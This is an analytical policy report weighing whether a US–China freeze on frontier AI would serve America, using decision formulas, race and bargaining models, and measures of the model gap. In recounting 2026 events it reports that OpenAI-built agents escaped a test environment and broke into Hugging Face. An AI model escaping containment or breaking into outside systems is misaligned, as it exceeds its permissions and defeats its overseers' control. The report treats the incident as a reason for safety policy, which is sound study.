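# Is the US lead in AI growing or shrinking, and does that make a freeze worth it for America?

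## What a lead is, what a freeze is, and why the question came up

The United States and China are the two leading countries in AI development, and in late 2026 the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. That year, the heads of several American AI companies began saying publicly that development may have to slow down, and some researchers want to pause it. The usual objection is that China would catch up.

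The simplest argument about the lead is that a country should keep developing AI if it expects to pull further ahead, since every month of development improves its position against its rival. If it expects the rival to catch up, it should try to get both sides to stop now, to preserve an advantage it would otherwise lose. By this reasoning, an American government deciding whether to seek a freeze would mainly need to know whether its lead is growing or shrinking.

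The simple version treats AI purely as a contest, although the main reason for proposing a freeze is that the models might endanger the country that builds them. It also assumes that China would agree to stop just when it expects to catch up, and it treats the lead as a single number.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. In a paper on how the US and China might stand in 2028, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient.

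The US lead in AI can mean at least two things. The model lead is how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Analysts often express it as how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. The compute lead is the ratio of American to Chinese AI computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times the compute corresponds to a model lead of roughly one to two years. But a follower with clever training methods can do better than its chips would suggest, so the compute lead can grow while the model lead shrinks.

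Neither measure is the same as national power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that one country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. On this view, a gap matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, such as attacking networks the other cannot defend. This is a fair criticism of loose talk about "winning", but the model lead is still worth measuring because the proposals to slow down or stop are about frontier models.

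Diffusion is the flow of ideas, methods and model outputs from leader to follower, by publication, hiring, copying or theft, and it spares the follower from having to discover everything itself. Distillation, one form of diffusion, is training a model on a stronger model's answers. In July 2026 Anthropic complained that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

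Export controls are the main American tool for holding China back. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and the government has revised the rules several times since. The argument for targeting hardware is that a government can block the sale of chips more easily than the spread of ideas. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost in early 2025, some people saw this as evidence that the controls had failed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become even more important.

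The last term is automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. This can be partial or complete. AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data, while full automation would mean a model building its successor with no human involved. Automated research could turn a small lead into a large one if the leader's models speed up its research. It is also a major reason people want to slow AI development.

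### Stopping together, slowing down and stopping alone

Three policies often go under the name of a "pause", and the lead plays a different part in each.

In this report, a freeze is an agreed and verified halt by both the United States and China to making frontier models more capable. Its effect on the US lead depends on the terms. If each country must stay at its current level, the American model lead survives. If the agreement only forbids going beyond the best existing model, Chinese companies would be allowed to catch up to that level, and the model lead would disappear. Unless the agreement also covers chips, the compute lead will keep changing, which affects who would move faster if the freeze ended or broke down.

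In a unilateral pause, one country stops while its rival continues. If the leading country pauses, its lead determines how long it can stop before the rival catches up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the United States leads by eight months and that China advances at the speed the United States kept before the pause. China would catch up eight months after the United States stopped.

Pacing means deliberately improving frontier models more slowly than possible, without stopping. If only one country does it, that country uses up its lead, as it would in a freeze, but more gradually. If the US has an eight-month lead and slows to half speed, China catches up after sixteen months. In general, a leader that is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its former speed is level with its rival after *L* / (1 − *s*) months. By then it is *L* months behind its own old schedule, whatever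 *s* is, so a milder slowdown spreads the same total delay over a longer period.

The essay *America First*, written after the July 2026 statement by laboratory staff, raises the possibility that the United States could slow down alone, because Chinese progress may depend on advances that spread from American laboratories. If so, a US slowdown would also slow China, and an eight-month lead would allow more than eight months of delay.

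The size of the lead and whether it is growing or shrinking are separate questions. The size determines how long the United States could delay on its own before losing its lead, and the trend helps determine when to seek an agreement. People who make the simple argument consider only the trend, and they treat a growing lead as a reason to race. Someone mainly worried about safety may see the same growing lead as more room to slow down.

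### How the question became live

The argument that China will catch up predates any proposal to pause. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, answered that a pause would simply benefit China. The laboratories did not pause. Amodei later objected to the letter for a different reason. The models of 2023 could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, so he thought researchers would have had little to study during a pause.

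By 2026 that had changed. In June Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or at least slow frontier model development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In July agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures the day after it came out, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and nearly 1,400 by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

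The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop them. This was less than the headlines implied, since they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories and said they wanted the option to pause rather than a pause itself. The newsletter Noahpinion breaks their case into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and building the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. One can accept the first two and still reject the third, for instance out of concern about China.

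Competing companies face the same problem as competing countries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone. A government can solve this within its own country by binding every company at once, but no authority can bind both the United States and China.

### Amodei's two essays

The proposal became more definite on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in suggested more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought that an extra year or two of safety research before models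 reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government help, because competition law can stand in the way.
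3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei doubts that the third step can be taken in full. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports his ranking of four possible agreements with Beijing. He considers a ban on using AI for biological weapons feasible, but thinks testing before release, through a global standards body, would be hard to enforce. He sees a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the American–Soviet arms treaties, as on the edge of possible, and a full pause as unlikely any time soon.

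The second step also involves China. Amodei wrote that America's ability to slow down "will be limited by the lead that U ...". That lead is the budget described above, and he wants to enlarge it by tightening export controls. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation. He thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger because Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent and, if they got through those, could dominate democracies militarily.

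In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that last point. The argument about authoritarian states is strong against a unilateral pause but much weaker against a freeze, because China would not build AI first under a freeze that both sides could verify. The remaining objections to a freeze are that the two governments may be unable to agree on one or check it, and that everyone would wait longer for the benefits.

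Amodei proposes legislation instead of a pause. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. Regulators could also block models that cross capability thresholds without matching safeguards. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) notes that he now prefers this approach to capping the compute for research. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day waiting period. Amodei still wants safety talks with China alongside firm export controls. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

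That claim depends on how much precaution is reasonable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days, kept up throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the waiting periods proposed so far would use up months of the lead, not years. Lifland thinks that safety needs many years, far more than the American lead could cover. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only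 if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

Others reject pacing as either too much of a slowdown or too little. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that pacing threatens both ways of winning, whether by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the free, modifiable models that the rest of the world builds on. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop.

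Export controls give the plan time for pacing, but they are also the part of it that Beijing most dislikes. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September essay as "fearmongering", although *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) found more scepticism than outright rejection among Chinese technologists and policy specialists. Noahpinion expects a comfortable American lead to make China more willing to cooperate on safety, but it could as easily make China unwilling to sign anything that locks the lead in.

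### The questions in order

Most of these disagreements depend on a few quantities and one or two judgements, and the later ones are hard to settle before the earlier ones.

1. What would the United States gain or lose by a freeze, given how it expects its lead to change and how dangerous it thinks continued development is?
2. How far ahead are American models, and is the calendar lag growing or shrinking?
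3. How large is the compute lead, and where are chip production and export controls taking it?
4. If the United States stopped, how many months would China need to catch up, and how would a freeze on both sides change that?
5. Would the first country to build far more powerful AI gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, or only a temporary one?
6. Given those answers, does the state of the lead favour racing, pacing or freezing, and would China accept a freeze on terms that the United States could also accept?

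## When a leader gains from a freeze: the decision in numbers

Racing and freezing are both gambles for the United States. Racing may leave it further ahead or behind, or it may end in a catastrophe that makes the ranking irrelevant. A freeze changes the odds of each outcome and delays the benefits of AI. A formula can show which disagreements affect whether a freeze is worth it, though it can't supply the odds.

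### The rule

Suppose the government picks a date, say ten years away, and asks where the country will stand by then under each policy. The answer depends on the following quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the United States ends ahead of China.
- *A* and *B* are what ending ahead and ending behind are worth to it.
- *c* is the chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI so badly that nobody's position matters any more. A catastrophe is worth zero.
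- *D* is the value of the benefits, such as new medicines and economic growth, that the country forgoes because of a freeze.

The chances differ between the two policies, so *p* and *c* carry an R for racing or an F for freezing:

Racing = (1 − cR) × [pR·A + (1 − pR)·B]

Freezing = (1 − cF) × [pF·A + (1 − pF)·B] − D

The expression in square brackets is the average value of the country's position if no catastrophe happens. The factor in front is the probability that no catastrophe happens.

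The two options have to be compared up to the same end date. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that under most proposals to limit AI, the limits would eventually end, because broad restrictions give up AI's benefits. The danger and the competition may both resume after that, so pF and cF have to cover the freeze and the years after it.

The simple argument about the lead is a special case of this rule. If a freeze involves no loss and leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged, then D is zero, cR equals cF, and the decision depends only on whether pR is greater than pF. Everyone who rejects the simple argument denies one of those two conditions.

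### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose ending ahead is worth 100, ending behind 20, and a catastrophe 0. A freeze that roughly preserves today's positions carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and forgoes benefits worth 5. If there is no catastrophe, the United States has a 75 per cent chance of ending ahead, which gives an expected value of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80. Freezing is therefore worth 0.95 × 80 − 5 = 71.

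Now suppose that racing carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the United States expects to pull away and has a 90 per cent chance of ending ahead, racing is worth 0.9 × 92 = 82.8, and it should race. If it expects China to draw level, so that its chance falls to 50 per cent, racing is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54, and it should freeze. To find the break-even point, set the two options equal and solve for pR:

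Break-even pR = [71 / (1 − cR) − B] / (A − B)

With cR at 0.10, this gives about 0.74. The table shows how the value of racing changes with the risk, while the value of freezing stays at 71.

| Chance of ending ahead by racing | Racing, cR = 0.05 | Racing, cR = 0.10 | Racing, cR = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 87.4 | 82.8 | 69.0 |
| 0.75 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.50 | 57.0 | 54.0 | 45.0 |
| Break-even chance | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

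At a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, even a leader that is 90 per cent sure of ending ahead does slightly better by freezing. Above 29 per cent, freezing is better however large the lead, because the value of certain victory multiplied by the chance of survival is less than 71, the value of a freeze.

A common mistake is to count the lead but ignore the risk of catastrophe. A leader who sets both chances of catastrophe to zero values freezing at 75 and racing from a strong position at 92, so racing looks like the easy choice. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe, the same leader should freeze. Newspaper commentators who argue about who is "winning" usually make this mistake, since they discuss only *p*.

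Another mistake is to confuse a freeze with a unilateral pause. Suppose the United States stops alone. Its chance of ending ahead drops to 40 per cent, and because China continues, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 10 to 8 per cent. The pause is then worth 0.92 × 52 − 5, or about 43, which is less than racing is worth even to a leader with a 50 per cent chance of staying ahead. On those assumptions, this is a good argument against pausing alone, but people often use it against a freeze as well.

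### Which input matters most

For a leader that expects to win, the chance of catastrophe matters most, point for point. If the leader's chance of ending ahead (pR) is 0.9 and the chance of catastrophe (cR) is 0.10, each extra percentage point of catastrophe risk lowers the value of racing by 0.92, while each extra point of pR raises it by 0.72. The leader therefore needs about 1.3 more points of pR to offset one more point of risk. At pR = 0.5, an extra point of risk lowers the value by 0.60, less than the 0.72 gained from an extra point of pR, because a country with poorer prospects has less to lose in a catastrophe.

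The result also depends on how widely the plausible values range. Moving pR from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the value of racing by about 29. For a leader with pR at 0.9, moving cR from 0.05 to 0.40 lowers it by about 32. Informed people disagree over ranges at least that wide. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) uses a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed as an illustration, and at that level racing is worth only 25 even if victory is certain.

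The decision depends on how much of the risk the freeze removes. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent with or without a freeze, freezing is worth 55 and racing from a strong position is worth 69. So a leader confident in its lead does worse by freezing if the freeze only postpones the danger. Advocates of a freeze have to show that the extra time makes AI safer, through safety research or better oversight. Amodei makes this kind of claim when he says that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, although he is arguing for pacing.

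People who want to race can also point to D, the medicines and growth lost to a freeze, because each point of D takes one point off the freeze's value. If D is 20 instead of 5, the freeze is worth only 56, and the break-even pR at a 25 per cent risk falls from 0.93 to 0.68. D could easily be that high for a long freeze. It would probably be lower for a short one, but a short freeze would also improve safety less.

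When coming second is tolerable, there is less reason to run an extra risk to come first. Suppose that B, the value of ending behind, is 60 because the leader's advantage is temporary. Freezing is then worth 80.5, while racing at a 25 per cent risk is worth 75 even if victory is certain. The case for racing is strongest when ending ahead is worth far more than ending behind, which depends on whether the first country to build much more powerful AI gains a decisive advantage.

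### How the lead affects the risk

So far the example has treated the chance of catastrophe and the chance of ending ahead as separate inputs. They are probably connected, because a country that thinks its rival is close behind has a reason to skip safety work.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner's level of precautions is *s*, the AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. In the worked example, ending behind is worth a fifth as much as ending ahead, which corresponds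 to an enmity of 0.8.

When the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's choice depends only on its lead, *G*, and the enmity, *e*. Suppose the leader takes precautions *s*. The follower can win only by cutting its own precautions to just below *s* − *G*, and an AI built that way is worth *s* − *G* to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = *G*/*e*. If the leader took more precautions than that, the follower would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. So the leader takes precautions of *G*/*e*, or complete precautions if its lead exceeds the enmity.

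To add this to the example, we can measure the gap in units of the head start that a team would get by dropping every precaution. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.72 allows precautions of 0.9 and leaves a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks by a sixth, to 0.60, precautions fall to 0.75 and the chance of disaster rises to 25 per cent. A shrinking lead therefore hurts the leader by lowering pR and raising cR, and both changes favour a freeze. Enmity matters as much as the gap. If ending behind were worth 40 instead of 20, enmity would be lower and a lead of 0.60 would be enough for complete precautions.

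More surprisingly, the paper finds that information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity, each with a capability between 0 and 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give no disaster risk if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is about 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and about 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the two are close, which happens more often than both being weak.

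The model leaves out luck, since the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. A state that is ahead by *k* in performance wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a lead wins it. (This is different from a decisive advantage, which is what the winner can do afterwards.) With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20. A lead in months therefore can't go into the rule directly as pR, because the same lead can mean a near-certain win or little better than an even chance, depending on how decisive the race is.

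They find that more decisive races are usually riskier, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more. They prove this for the cases in which states know nothing or know only their own capability. Where capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than an extremely indecisive one. Decisiveness also affects whether public information is more dangerous than private information. In the case they plot, with high enmity, it is more dangerous when *m* is above about 6 and safer when *m* is below that. When capabilities are public, some states learn that they are far apart and compete less, while others learn that they are close and compete harder.

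American and Chinese companies both release models that outsiders can test, so part of the race is already public. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Training larger versions of known models looks more like iteration. If so, publishing a precise measurement of the American lead could itself increase the risk if the lead has become very small, but should reduce it if the lead is large.

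Their historical examples fit the model, but they chose them as illustrations, so the fit is weaker evidence than a test would be. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force expected it to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. Mistakenly believing it was behind, the United States started a race and built up rapidly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, but it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

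A larger gap between leader and follower can instead raise the risk when enmity is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. In the paper's model, countries choose between using a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. A hostile follower that is behind but still within reach of the leader may gamble on the technology, since caution would mean losing. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower doesn't use the technology unless it catches up.

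So the claim that a shrinking lead makes racing more dangerous is plausible but not established. It holds if the main danger is a leader that hurries because a rival is close, but not if the main danger is a desperate follower. None of these models includes the option of a verified freeze, so they describe how cR might change but provide little information about cF.

### When each side wants to stop

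Suppose that a freeze locks in the gap on the day it starts, and that both governments care only about position. Suppose also that the American lead is six months today, will be ten months next year, and will be four months in three years. The United States would want the freeze to start next year, when its lead is largest, while China would want to wait three years, or longer if it expects to overtake, so they would not prefer the same date. A leader that proposes a freeze to protect its position also reveals that it expects to lose ground, which gives the follower a reason to wait.

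The same is true in the example. Suppose the follower assigns the same values as the leader to ending ahead and to ending behind, faces the same risks, and also loses 5 in benefits from a freeze. Its chance of ending ahead is one minus the leader's.

| Racing odds for the leader, and risk | Leader races | Leader freezes | Follower races | Follower freezes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pR = 0.90, cR = 0.10 | 82.8 | 71 | 25.2 | 33 |
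| pR = 0.90, cR = 0.25 | 69.0 | 71 | 21.0 | 33 |
| pR = 0.50, cR = 0.10 | 54.0 | 71 | 54.0 | 33 |
| pR = 0.50, cR = 0.25 | 45.0 | 71 | 45.0 | 33 |

Both sides gain from a freeze only in the second row. When the lead is growing and the risk is low, the follower wants a freeze and the leader refuses. These positions reverse when the lead is shrinking.

Adding the two sides' payoffs together shows why. One side's gain in position is the other's loss, so *p* drops out of the total. A freeze makes the two countries jointly better off only if the reduction in risk, multiplied by A + B, exceeds the total benefits they forgo. In the example, that requires (cR − 0.05) × 120 > 10, so racing must carry a risk of catastrophe above about 13 per cent. Only a risk above that level allows a division of the gains that could, in theory, satisfy both countries.

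The terms of a freeze can help make it acceptable to both sides when timing alone can't. In the last row, each side gets 45 by racing, and the follower would reject a freeze that gives the leader a 75 per cent chance of ending ahead. Both sides do better than by racing if the leader's chance is between about 41 and 59 per cent. The looser kind of freeze, which lets the follower catch up to the best existing model, might bring the leader's chance into that range. A leader with a shrinking lead can therefore still get a freeze that is worth having, but it will probably have to give up part of its lead.

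The risk also limits how long a leader should wait for a better moment. Suppose that waiting a year would raise pF from 0.75 to 0.80, and so raise the value of the freeze from 71 to 74.8. The wait is worthwhile only if the chance of a catastrophe during that year is below about 5 per cent. Waiting for the lead to peak therefore makes sense only for a government that thinks the danger is distant.

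These calculations assume that the two sides agree on the odds. If each believes it will win, both may prefer to race, even though at least one must be wrong. The calculations also assume that both sides see the same danger, and whether Beijing does is a separate question.

### Why both sides may fail to reach a deal

Political scientists have studied a closely related problem in the causes of war. War destroys things both sides want, so there should normally be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that rational states miss such settlements mainly because either they have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they can't commit to keeping the bargain.

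The commitment problem is the one that bears on a changing lead. A rising state wants to avoid being attacked while it is weak, so it would like to promise a declining state that it won't exploit its future strength. But nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. The declining state may therefore fight now, even if it never expects to be attacked, because, in Fearon's account, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later. Before the First World War, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but it would have had good reason to break that promise once it was stronger.

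Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose that fighting destroys a share *d* of the prize, and the declining state's chance of winning is *q* today but will fall by *g*. If it fights now, the declining state can expect *q*(1 − *d*). If it waits, its rival can then demand (1 − *q* + *g*)(1 − *d*), and the declining state keeps the rest. For states that care about the long run, fighting now is better when *g*(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, a fall of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause war.

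Both papers are about war, but an AI race has a similar structure, since each side risks destroying something both want in the hope of locking in a larger share of it. With *d* set to a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe and victory treated as all or nothing, a leader would prefer racing to a freeze if it expected its chance of ending ahead to fall by more than about 33 percentage points during the freeze, for instance because its rival kept building data centres or made secret progress. The leader could tolerate a gradual loss of its advantage but not a sudden breakout by its rival, which is why the terms on chips and verification affect pF so much.

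If the American lead is growing, China is the declining state and fears the peace it will have to accept. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to a race for superintelligence and concludes that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war, with the commitment problem contributing most. The worked example leaves out this risk, but a leader that races because its lead is growing should count it in cR along with the risk of accidents.

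One way around the commitment problem, which Fearon mentions, is for a rising state to limit the sources of its new strength so as to avoid an attack. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) proves that if two states can negotiate over the things that make them powerful, and not only over who gets what, shifts in power never lead to war, however large or fast they are. In its model, both states know everything relevant and can transfer military resources freely. A freeze is an attempt at this kind of bargain. A promise about how a country will use superior AI is hard to believe, but the other side can more easily trust a limit on building it if they can check compliance.

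The result depends on those assumptions, and Chadefaux also shows how third parties, domestic politics and problems of fungibility can make such negotiations not worth pursuing. All three apply to AI. Other countries may advance while the two leaders pause, and companies may resist. The fungibility problem looks especially serious, because the chips that train frontier models also run ordinary commercial services. A country that gives up compute therefore loses economic output too, which it mostly wouldn't by giving up missiles.

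Kydd (2000), in *Arms races and arms control*, supplies the best theoretical argument for racing from a position of strength. In the model, arms races arise when two states have a conflict of interest and there is doubt about whether at least one of them can sustain higher military spending. Such a race doesn't necessarily make war more likely, and may make it less likely by reducing uncertainty about relative power. It follows that a country that believes it can afford to outspend its rival could race for a while to show the rival that it can't keep up, and might then get a settlement on better terms. An American official who trusts the US compute lead could reason the same way. Kydd also finds that arms control is hard to achieve in the very disputes where uncertainty could lead to war.

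Kydd's argument applies only partly to AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues place his work among studies of races to accumulate arms while the technology stays fixed, where the main dangers are war and wasted money. In a race to develop a new and risky technology, development itself can cause a disaster. A demonstration of strength then risks disaster as well as money, and if it shows that the two sides are nearly level, both may cut corners on safety. The argument is strongest for a leader confident that its lead is large and the risk of catastrophe is low.

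### Treating the United States as one actor

These calculations all treat the United States as a single decision-maker with one set of values. Fearon explicitly makes the same assumption, and notes that leaders who benefit from a war without suffering its losses may choose one that a unified state would avoid. Powell describes a related mechanism in which a ruling faction may prefer conflict to a settlement if winning helps it stay in power, even though the country as a whole would do better to settle.

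In AI, the country's interests differ greatly from those of its parts, because private companies do the racing. A company that stops alone loses customers to other American companies. That is a serious loss for the company, but it hardly belongs in D because for the country it is mostly a transfer. The company also bears only a small part of the harm from a national catastrophe. Racing can therefore be in a company's interest even when the national sum favours a freeze, so the company's public statements about what "America" needs are weak evidence about that sum.

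Counting the country as one team also understates the risk. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams always increases the danger when capabilities are public. With maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, as before, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from about 42 to about 67 per cent. Several American companies racing one another as well as China are closer to the five-team case, although they presumably mind each other's success less than they would mind China's. In the model, having fewer competing teams and less enmity reduces the danger. Common standards that bind every American company, as in the second step of Amodei's plan, would help achieve this without any agreement with China.

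Divisions within a country can help an agreement as well as obstruct it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes people who want arms control for disarmament, for stability and for national advantage, and describes how the Nixon administration's 1972 treaty limiting missile defences served all three aims. Groups with opposed goals could support the same agreement partly because they expected to benefit at different times. An AI freeze could attract a similar coalition in Washington, of officials who want to preserve the American lead over the next few years and researchers who want more time to make AI safe. But Chinese officials can hear the first group's argument too, and the terms will look worse to them as that argument gains support in Congress.

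## How to measure the gap between American and Chinese models

The United States' chance of ending up ahead depends partly on how far ahead it is now. Published estimates of American models' lead over Chinese models in 2026 range from a few weeks to about eight months, and estimates of how far one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, trails differ by six months.

Nobody can observe a model's general ability directly, so analysts look at its results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, or count how often people prefer its answers to another model's. They report the gap as either a difference in scores or a lag in time. The lag is more useful for deciding how long the United States could safely wait, but many news reports give only the difference in scores.

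### The Epoch index and the lag in months

The most widely used calendar lag comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one ability score for each model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains the method, which comes from exam statistics. For each benchmark, Epoch estimates a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope, which is how sharply results rise with ability. It then finds the ability scores that best predict all the results. This method accounts for each test's difficulty and lets analysts compare models that took different tests. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 scores about 126, and its GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150.

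To turn scores into months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on a given day and counts the time since the best American score was last at or below that level. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, fourteen months after GPT-4's release. By December 2025, when the data end, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

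The frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point is worth a little under a month. But a gap in points doesn't always convert to months at that rate. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. From January to May 2026, the open models were on average four months and 8 points behind, though 8 points should take about seven months at 14 points a year.

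This is probably because American models improved unusually fast in that period. When the leader makes a sudden jump, the gap in points widens at once. The calendar lag grows by only one day per day, because it measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, not how far the leader has advanced since. A lag of four months can therefore correspond to a large difference in ability.

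### Arena ratings and percentages

In April 2026 many reports gave a much smaller number. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "collapsed to 2.7%". The figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, and is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, was rated 1,464.

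Arena ratings work like chess ratings, so a difference of *d* points predicts how often the higher-rated model wins:

Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With *d* = 39 this gives 0.556, so people would prefer the American model to the Chinese one in about 56 per cent of comparisons, if we ignore ties.

That is a small difference, but the 2.7 per cent is meaningless because it is 39 divided by 1,464 on a scale with an arbitrary zero point. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, all the predicted win rates would stay the same and the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent. We also can't convert a 56 per cent win rate into months without knowing when the best American model last had a rating of 1,464.

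The comparison with 2023 has a similar problem. The Next Web gives a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points for May 2023, but those figures came from major benchmarks, where a score is the share of tasks a model gets right. A fall from 31.6 to 2.7 therefore compares benchmark scores with popularity ratings. Chinese models caught up a lot after 2023, as the ECI also shows, but we can't work out by how much from these two numbers.

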